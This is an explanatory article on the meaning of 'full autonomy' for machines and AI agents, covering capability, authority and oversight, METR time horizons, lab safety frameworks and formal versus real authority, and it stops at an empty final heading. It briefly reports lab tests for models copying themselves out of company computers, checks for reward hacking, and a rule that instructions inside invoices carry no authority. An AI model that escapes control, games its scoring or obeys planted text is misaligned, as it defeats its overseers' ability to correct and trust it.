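# What "full autonomy" means: capability, authority and absence of oversight

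## Why do people disagree about whether full autonomy is a myth?

"Full autonomy" commonly refers to a machine working without people. Car makers use the phrase for driverless cars, armies for weapons, and software companies for programs that carry out tasks on a computer. It has no agreed definition, and well-informed people use it to make opposing claims. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), counts full autonomy among the myths of robotics. In his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, as quoted in a review by Hathaway, he describes the mistake as thinking that "robots, today or in the future, can operate entirely on their own". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) urges developers not to build such systems. The two positions seem to conflict, because there would be no need to warn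 developers against building something impossible.

Yet both can be right. Mindell means that a person remains somewhere in the network around every working robot. Mitchell and colleagues are describing software that writes and runs its own code outside any limits fixed in advance. A program could do that while people still chose its purpose, paid for its computers and read its reports.

Mindell belongs to a loose group of historians and human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together. The group draws on machines with long service records, such as airliners, spacecraft and submersibles. Mindell is also a pilot with more than 1,000 hours of flying time, according to MIT News' *Robots and us*. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) for engineers, prompted by a report on military autonomy from the Defense Science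 Board, which advises the Pentagon. Their line of criticism has continued since chatbots arrived. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), for example, treats autonomy as one of the narratives that surround AI.

AI-risk writers argue that advanced AI could cause severe harm by acting beyond human control, but they work in different settings and worry about different systems. Mitchell and colleagues work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and discuss products already on sale. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), who write from a Swedish university, also worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks. Their paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, has nearly the same title as that of Mitchell and colleagues, but they define "fully autonomous" differently, as AI that can develop its own objectives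 and runs without responsible human oversight. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler separates two fears that readers easily confuse, one about a superintelligence with goals of its own and one about cars, weapons and similar systems to which people are already handing over control.

### Capability, authority and oversight

Soldiers and engineers noticed some time ago that the word "autonomy" is ambiguous. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) complained that people use it for three unrelated things: the chain of command between a person and a machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision it automates. He concluded that "full autonomy" was meaningless. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguished two meanings, self-sufficiency (the ability to look after oneself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Researchers still use this distinction, and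 *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) bases its experiments on it.

A slightly different division fits the dispute over full autonomy better. It separates whether a machine can act on its own, whether it is allowed to, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop it.

**Capability** is what a machine can do unaided, for a stated task under stated conditions. A claim about capability is incomplete without both. Scharre's example is a car that drives itself to a destination that a person picks. It needs no help with the driving but has no part in choosing where to go. A thermostat can keep a living room warm for years unaided, but, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out, nobody designed it to work outdoors in Antarctica. The thermostat also shows that complexity is a poor guide to capability, since a simple device can be entirely capable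 at its job.

**Authority** is the set of decisions that people permit a machine to make and carry out without asking. It depends on an arrangement between people and can change overnight while the machine stays the same. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a robot that can run a warehouse by itself but is not thereby authorised to work on the same terms in a care home. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software that companies deploy.

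**Oversight** is people's monitoring of a machine together with their power to intervene in time. The test for it is "Would anyone notice and be able to stop it?" A guard who watches a screen but has no way to reach the machine therefore does not oversee it, and neither does someone who has the off switch but is asleep. Many people use "autonomy" to mean the absence of oversight.

Authority and oversight are easy to treat as one thing. Bradshaw and colleagues' notion of self-directedness covers both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also combines them, defining autonomy as how far designers let a system run without its user's involvement. But a shop can give a new cashier the authority to make refunds without asking anyone, while the manager oversees every refund by watching from beside the till.

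"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law, and Wheeler's superintelligence does something like that when it generates its own goals. A philosopher might object that the three questions leave out this oldest meaning, which is fair as a point about the word, but covering it does not require a fourth question. Whether a machine can form goals that nobody gave it is a question of capability, and whether it may act on them is a question of authority. If it acts on them without permission, the question is one of oversight, meaning whether anyone can see what it is doing and step in.

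### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe authority and oversight by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system senses something, chooses a response and acts.

A human is **in the loop** when a person must approve each action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) described South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot as able to detect people in the Demilitarized Zone but needing a human command to fire. A human is **on the loop** when the machine acts by itself and a person can watch and stop it. A human is **out of the loop** when a person can do neither. Scharre's examples of this are a mine and a toaster, which both run without help once someone has set them going. Which of the three terms applies doesn't depend on how clever a machine is or how much harm it can do.

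The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is the hardest to draw, because a person can be on the loop in name only. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, has a human operator. But the military writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, estimated that the operator had half a second to overrule it and that few would try. For such reasons, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. Yet it exempts C-RAM and similar systems because it considers them better described as "automatic", meaning that they run through a pre-programmed sequence. The exemption changes the test for full autonomy from what the operator can do to how complex the machine is.

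American policy defines autonomy in weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than by the weapon's technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The primer says the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It gives "human out of the loop" and "full autonomy" as other names for that idea. These definitions come from the directive's January 2023 version and may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

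The loop vocabulary therefore covers authority and oversight, but not capability. Putting a person "in the loop" withholds authority from the machine, since each action needs that person's approval. "On the loop" and "out of the loop" differ in oversight. A system with a human in the loop may still be able to do the whole job alone.

### An agent that pays invoices

Much of the recent argument is about AI agents. An AI agent is, roughly, a program that takes a goal, works out the steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. Many current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

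"Roughly" is as good as it gets, because Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term has no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, for which agents are "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, for which the point is that the language model directs its own steps and its own use of tools. A definition by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* adopts, includes "limited external control". OpenAI's wording leans towards capability, Anthropic's towards who decides how to proceed, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's towards how little anyone outside can do about it. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, asks only for "a degree of autonomy" in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, which leaves open what there is a degree of. (It keeps "agentic AI" for systems in which several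 agents work together over longer periods.)

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to pay its invoices overnight. The agent checks the day's invoices against the firm's orders and sends the payments through the bank. It handles 97 of every 100 invoices correctly without help. It can make payments of up to 500 euros without approval, but the owner must approve larger ones in the morning. Every payment is recorded in a log, which the bookkeeper reads on Fridays.

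The salesman who supplied the agent would call it almost fully autonomous, because it processes 97 in 100 invoices correctly without human help. He is talking about capability, and his figure applies to this firm's ordinary invoices. It is no reason to trust the agent with the payroll, or with a supplier who bills in yen.

The owner, who takes autonomy to mean authority, would say the system is not fully autonomous because it cannot pay a bill for 501 euros until she approves it.

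An auditor who looked at the log would say that the agent is fully autonomous for small payments from one Friday to the next. If it pays 400 euros into the wrong account on Monday night, the bookkeeper finds out on Friday, when the money may be hard to get back. A fault that starts on Friday night, after she has read the log, can recur for seven nights before she reads it again. Her review can prevent later mistakes, but oversight requires the power to intervene in time, and she reads the log too late to stop the current week's errors.

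All three have their facts right, and they could agree on every entry in the log and still give different answers. Asking whether a human is in the loop doesn't produce a single verdict on the agent either, because the answer can change from one invoice to the next on the same night. The owner is in the loop when an invoice for 2,000 euros comes in, but nobody is when the next one is for 80 euros.

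### Equivocation

A word with several meanings causes problems only when its meaning shifts in the middle of an argument. Logicians call this shift **equivocation**, and it means the conclusion does not follow. For example, a driver might see a sign that reads "Fine for parking here" and conclude that parking there is fine. A logic textbook from AU Press says that everyone must use the same terms in the same ways for an argument to work.

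A simple test is to read the word with one meaning throughout, then with the other, and check whether the argument holds each time. The website Fallacy Files applies this test to a more contentious example. If "fine" means a penalty, the sign is correct but the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion does follow if "fine" means acceptable, but that is not what the sign means. The driver's argument fails on both readings, and it sounded plausible only because the word changed meaning halfway.

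People can make the same mistake with "full autonomy", in both directions. An alarmed employee of the invoice firm might reason that the agent is fully autonomous, that nobody controls a fully autonomous machine, and that nobody therefore controls the agent. If "fully autonomous" means able to do the job unaided, the first claim is close to true but the second is false, because a very able machine can still need the owner's approval for every large payment. If it means free of anyone's control, the second claim is true, but the agent's record of 97 correct invoices in 100 is no evidence for the first.

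The owner can make the opposite mistake. People decided what the agent is for, but nobody is watching it on Monday night. She might reason that no machine is fully autonomous, since people always decide what it is for, and wrongly reassure herself that somebody must be watching the agent.

Two people can also end up in a dispute, even if both reason well, when each consistently uses a different meaning of the same word. *Part Two*, a textbook chapter from University of Minnesota Libraries, illustrates this with a parable that Abraham Lincoln told during the American Civil War. A shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat. The sheep thanks him as its liberator, and the wolf denounces him as the destroyer of liberty. They agree about what the shepherd did. A careful definition of "liberty" would show that both descriptions can be true, but it would not end the conflict, because the wolf would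 still want the sheep.

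## What does it mean for a machine to do a task unaided?

Like any claim about capability, the salesman's figure for the invoice agent depended on the task and the conditions. It also depended on the standard for counting an invoice as handled correctly. If any of the three changes, an unmodified machine may go from capable to useless.

OpenAI's results for its own research agents show how much an agent's success can depend on the task. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests.

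An agent's results also depend on its surroundings and on the standard used to judge its work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents' results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. A colleague might still send back code that passes every automatic test.

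"Fully capable" is therefore incomplete unless the writer says which tasks it covers. It may mean capable of one task, as a pocket calculator is of arithmetic, or of every task in a job. A bookkeeper who pays invoices also rings suppliers about missing deliveries and notices when a regular customer stops paying, and an agent that never gets a payment wrong may be able to do neither. The most demanding meaning covers every task a person can do, and no score on a single task or job comes near to establishing that.

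An agent that is reliable at single tasks can still be unreliable at a whole job. If closing the month's accounts takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will complete all 20 without a mistake only about 54% of the time, assuming errors at different steps are independent.

### What counts as help

A student can take an exam unaided despite having had teachers and an exam hall provided by the school, because everyone understands that "unaided" rules out being given answers and allows other help. People who describe a machine as working unaided rarely say what help they are allowing.

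A machine can get help during a task, such as a hint, a correction, or a person taking over at a hard moment. It also depends on background support from the people who supply its power, maintain its hardware, train its model and decide what it is for. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which excludes hints but allows a supply of electricity. If only help during the task counts, many machines work unaided, even ones as simple as a toaster. Counting background support as well would mean that no machine or person has ever done anything unaided.

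It can be hard to tell whether setting a machine's goal counts as helping with the task. A passenger who picks the destination isn't helping with the driving, but in research, deciding which question is worth asking may be the hardest part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Whether the intern does research unaided depends on whether those decisions are part of the research.

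The researchers also sometimes intervened after a task had begun. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so fewer than half of those successes were unaided. Udinmwen reports that by November agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. The two figures don't show a trend, because Udinmwen's is a share of all the tasks and eWeek's is a share of the successful ones.

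METR requires the agent to work alone during each test run. It treats the human work around the runs as background support. Before the runs, staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the task, and adjust the set-up on a small batch of practice tasks. They restart runs when the equipment breaks. Afterwards, reviewers check for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR estimates that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more, although the runs themselves should take about a day.

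### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided is METR's **time horizon**. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and a January 2026 version of the task set has 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result.

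METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For three people who took 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70, so one slow worker has less effect. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. The people timed are new to the project, as a new employee would be, so someone who already knew it might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

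The agent then attempts each task six times, and the scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR plots the results against the time humans take on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, one way to write the curve is

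*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β

The left-hand side is the odds of success, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an invented agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Time a skilled person takes | Successes in 100 runs | Odds of success |
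|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 | about 16 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 20 | 1 to 4 |

Making a task four times as long cuts the agent's odds of success to a quarter of what they were, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is 4 hours and the 80% horizon is 1 hour. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be 4 hours divided by 99, or about two and a half minutes. Someone could truthfully describe this agent as capable of four-hour tasks or of two-minute tasks, depending on how often it has to be right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

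An agent may succeed every time at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time at others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone planning to use such an agent would want to know which group a task belonged to, but the horizon doesn't show that.

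### The 2026 figures

Horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian give 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By March 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally, because the test suite had few very long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

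METR published new results on November 20, covering much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier calculated a doubling time of about seven months over the longer record that starts with GPT-2 in 2019.

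The human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates, which matters more for the horizons than for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis of METR's published data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size. There is strong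 evidence that newer models can do harder tasks, but "ten times as capable" has no clear meaning.

Results are weaker where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The author and investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal describes, used companies' internal data to estimate horizons on real work at an 80% success rate. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Both sets of numbers could be right, since they cover different tasks, settings and standards of success, but the gap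 is a reason not to apply a figure from one to the other. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who do this by treating the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted to work alone for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do. How long people let agents run is a separate quantity, which Anthropic has studied in its own usage data.

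METR gives the agent a task and the tools for it, so the result can't show what an employer should permit it to do. Nobody interrupts the agent to change its instructions, so the test doesn't show how it would respond if somebody did. Nothing outside the test depends on the outcome. An agent that gives up and an agent that wrecks the project both score as failures, though an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

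### Autonomy as a laboratory test category

AI laboratories have used "autonomy" to name a capability to test for. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy for checking whether models have dangerous abilities, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. At the lower levels of model autonomy, a model could complete well-defined jobs with suitable tools, and at the highest it could do AI research by itself or copy itself out of the company's computers and keep running elsewhere. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 also had an "autonomy" category, for models able to acquire resources and run more copies of themselves.

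Later versions tend to name the work instead. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework added "AI self-improvement" to the tracked categories and removed model autonomy. It put "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" on a secondary list of abilities for further research. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a threshold for "Autonomous AI Research and Development", which keeps the word but applies it to a particular job. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also joins the two subjects, describing a single programme for "autonomous capabilities" and the automation of AI research. A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. AI can speed up research a great deal while people stay involved at every step, so this is no longer a question about unaided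 work.

In these frameworks, a high autonomy result means that a model could do certain things if someone started it. It doesn't show that the company permits the model to do them, or that nobody is watching. The 2023 category does touch on oversight, because a model that could copy itself to outside computers might escape its developers' control. But the category tests whether the model could do this, and a model with that ability can still be under supervision.

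### The invoice agent at 99.9%

Suppose the supplier improves the invoice agent so that it handles 99.9% of the firm's ordinary invoices correctly instead of 97%. If the firm receives 1,000 a month, failures drop from 30 to 1. The bookkeeper has fewer mistakes to correct, and the owner has a better reason to raise the 500-euro limit.

Until she decides to raise it, the agent has no more authority than before. The better figure still applies only to the firm's ordinary invoices. The bookkeeper also reads the log no more often, so the month's one failure can go unnoticed for as long as any of the 30 could before the upgrade.

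## What does it mean for a machine to be allowed to decide?

Authority is a permission that people grant, limit and withdraw. The owner of the invoice firm can raise her agent's payment limit from 500 euros to 2,000 with one sentence to the agent's supplier, and lower it again the next morning.

Authority also comes in degrees. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a proposal for organisations that take advice from AI, treats the amount of authority an AI has as something to set and adjust separately from its recommendations. An organisation can give a recommendation a little weight or a lot relative to its own tested procedures. Under the proposal, that weight depends mainly on outside evidence rather than on the system's own statements of confidence. For example, an invoice agent's label of "99% certain" on every payment wouldn't justify a higher limit, but a check of last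 year's payments against the bank statements might.

### Acting, choosing the means and choosing the goal

An agent that sends the payments on the owner's list has permission to act, meaning to carry out steps someone else has chosen. If it may also decide which bills to pay today and which to hold until they are due, it has permission to choose the means. If it may decide that the firm should spend less on packaging, and may then look for a cheaper supplier, it has permission to choose the goal.

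A broader permission doesn't have to include the narrower ones. The owner could let the agent draw up the whole payment schedule but send the money herself, and the agent would then choose the means without acting. Whether something is a means or a goal also depends on the point of view. Paying suppliers on time is the agent's goal, but for the owner it is a means of keeping them.

Whoever grants permission must therefore specify which sub-goals it covers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" for tasks with real-world actions. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a budget of $4,000, a 24-hour deadline and the use of one saved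 travel account, and asks the user to confirm. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it expires, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

The rules are much stricter about goals. A model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and it may not treat self-preservation, gathering computing power or even OpenAI's own revenue as ends in themselves. It also shouldn't set out to benefit humanity on its own initiative, although benefiting humanity is OpenAI's stated mission. OpenAI acknowledged when it published the rules that its models did not yet fully follow them.

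In practice, too, people seem to keep more of the decisions about what to do than about how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per user message in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

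Anthropic counted choosing an approach as planning, however, so Claude's 30% share may consist largely of choices about means rather than goals. An AI model classified the decisions by reading transcripts. The figures record who made each decision, but whoever made it may not have had the right to do so.

### Who grants permission and who answers for the result

Several parties may have a say in what a machine is allowed to do. The company that trains a model sets some limits, the firm that builds a product on it adds others, and the person using the product gives instructions within those limits. OpenAI ranks them in that order, with root rules at the top that nobody in a conversation can override. By default, text that the model finds in a web page, a file or another program's output has no authority. If an invoice contained the line "pay this one without approval", the agent should treat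 it as information about the invoice, and probably as a reason for suspicion. An agent that delegates work to other agents must hold them to the scope it received, so it can't give them permissions it doesn't have.

Allowing a machine to decide does not remove responsibility from the people who developed or used it. Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts says it closes off a defence that some AI developers had tried to use.

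The rule removes only one excuse, and defendants can still bring evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill noted that the state already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. If a Californian firm's agent emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger, the firm could not defend itself by saying the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The rule also doesn't settle how the firm and the agent's developer should split any damages.

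### ExxonMobil's two scales

*Separating Capability from Permission*, which Haining Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil published in July 2026, rates each AI system on two scales. The Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5) describes what the system can do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5) describes what the company lets it do.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the system may do (A) |
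|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called | Run one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
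| 5 | Run a whole operation over long periods | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, and this rating caps the permission level, so a C4 system can go no higher than A4. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether people could undo it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. The final level depends mostly on the risk assessment, for which ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaires. Another company with a different risk tolerance could follow the same procedure and give the same system a different level.

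The main example is a system that manages data from drilling sensors. An engineer can ask it to "find and fix data gaps". A supervising agent passes the work to specialised sub-agents, which locate the missing data, read the logs to find the cause and start a backfill job to fill the gap. Zheng and colleagues rate each sub-agent C3 but the whole system C4, because together the sub-agents turn a broad goal into a chain of tasks and complete them. The system falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

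ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. A person watches the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. The company decided against A4 because an unsupervised backfill job could corrupt other systems that depend on the data, introduce errors without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing. A3 was acceptable because engineers can check the output against the true data, each sub-agent reasons in only three or four steps, and people can undo the repairs. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because people can only undo errors they notice. Zheng and colleagues also consider A2 workable, with people carrying out the repairs the system suggests. The company could move between A2 and A3 without re-rating the system's capability.

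A second system advises engineers at oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 field reports a year to review. It rates C3, but ExxonMobil allows it only to advise (A2). There is often no independent way to check its conclusions, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

Together, the examples show that a large company can deliberately hold a system below its technical limit and give its reasons. It is less clear whether the company picked the right levels, because Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of the framework to future work. The A-levels also combine authority with oversight. Moving from A3 to A4 gives the agent the right to take consequential steps without approval and also removes its supervisor.

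### Does capability cap permission?

The pairing of C4 with A4 as a maximum could be a fact about machines or advice to the people who run them. A related fact is that a machine can't use permission to do something it can't do at all. For example, permission to plan makes no difference to an agent that is unable to plan.

But people can permit a machine to do something it does badly. The invoice firm could let its agent pay bills in yen, even though the agent would sometimes pay them wrongly. ExxonMobil's scale caps a C1 system at A1, where a machine never starts anything by itself. Yet for decades people have let thermostats, which are less capable than most C1 systems, switch the heating on without asking. The cap is therefore false as a description of what people do, and works only as a recommendation.

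Zheng and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a less capable system may get more freedom "within a tightly constrained scope". Their table can't represent such a case, because at higher A-levels people supervise less and the machine's task is also bigger. The thermostat has no supervisor but a tiny task. The cap is good advice for broad tasks, where an incompetent machine can do a lot of damage, but applying it to narrow tasks would require someone to supervise the thermostat.

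People also often permit less than a machine could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic argues that if capability alone had driven this growth, it should have jumped each time a better model came out. Growing trust is a plausible explanation, but Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some experienced users may eventually have changed a setting they never liked.

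### Formal and effective authority

Suppose the agent proposes 40 large payments each morning, and the owner of the invoice firm approves them all within minutes. She still has **formal authority**, the recognised right to make the decision. But the agent has most of the **effective authority**, the actual influence over what the firm decides, because she approves whatever it proposes.

A high approval rate is not enough to show that this has happened. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading. But a perfectly careful owner would also have approved 97 of every 100 payments from the original invoice agent, because 97 were correct. We would also need to know whether approval depends on the quality of the proposal. Users reject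 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they evidently don't approve everything, but plans may also give them more to disagree with.

A machine that selects which proposals people see can gain effective authority even if they read each one carefully. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that draw up options for managers and describe the trade-offs between them. If the system presents three suppliers and leaves out a fourth, a manager can choose carefully among the three but has no say over the fourth.

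### Aghion and Tirole's model

The idea comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which calls effective authority "real authority". Its model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. Both are people, such as a chief executive and a division manager.

The principal and the agent face at least three possible projects, which look identical at the start. One would be best for the principal and one would be best for the agent, and these may be the same project. For each of them, at least one project would be so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both put effort into investigating. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent learns everything with probability *e* and otherwise nothing. The agent then makes a recommendation, and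 the principal decides.

If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his favourite, because it benefits her on average and choosing without information might be disastrous. So his choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although she could overrule him every time.

| Outcome | Probability | *E* = 0.8, *e* = 0.5 | *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
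| She is informed and picks her favourite | *E* | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Only he is informed, and his choice prevails | (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 0.10 | 0.04 |

An attentive principal with a mediocre agent loses one decision in ten to him. A busy principal with an excellent agent loses about three in four, though her formal rights are the same. If either principal gave her agent the right to decide, his choice would prevail whenever he was informed. With the same values of *E* and *e*, his share of decisions would rise from 0.10 to 0.50 in the first case but only from 0.76 to 0.95 in the second, because the busy principal seldom knows enough to use the right she is giving up.

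How much she should mind depends on how far their aims agree. Aghion and Tirole write *B* for her profit from her favourite project and α for the fraction of it that she can expect from his. Before the cost of her own investigation, her expected profit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

If α is 0.9, this comes to 0.89*B* for the attentive principal and 0.88*B* for the busy one, so the busy principal loses almost nothing by giving up most of her influence. If α is 0.5, the figures are 0.85*B* and 0.58*B*.

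The result that she accepts whatever he recommends requires α to be above zero, so that his favourite still benefits her on average. Aghion and Tirole mention an exception in a footnote. If one of the serious options would lose her money, and he can prove what he knows, she can still use her formal authority, though weakened by her ignorance, to refuse to sign until he shows her that his proposal isn't that one. Similarly, an owner who knows nothing about a payment can ask to see the matching delivery note before approving it.

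The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing, whereas a real manager may half understand a proposal. And *E* and *e* can't be set separately, because each person's effort depends on the other's. The principal's gain from a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.9, that is 0.55*B* when *e* is 0.5 and only about 0.15*B* when *e* is 0.95. As the agent gets better, she has less reason to check his work, so an increase in capability can shift effective authority to him without anyone deciding to grant it. The agent, in turn, works less hard if he expects her to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why a boss may want to give away the right to decide. She loses control, but her subordinate shows more initiative.

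Overwork and hurry also increase the subordinate's influence. A principal with many subordinates has less time to learn about each one's projects, and one with an urgent decision makes only a brief check. Sometimes she lets the agent act first and keeps the right to reverse him at some expense. She then reverses him only when the mistake would be more expensive than the reversal. The invoice firm works this way for payments under 500 euros. If recovering money from a wrong account takes 60 euros' worth of the bookkeeper's time, the firm will let a mistaken payment of 40 euros stand.

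### An AI in the model

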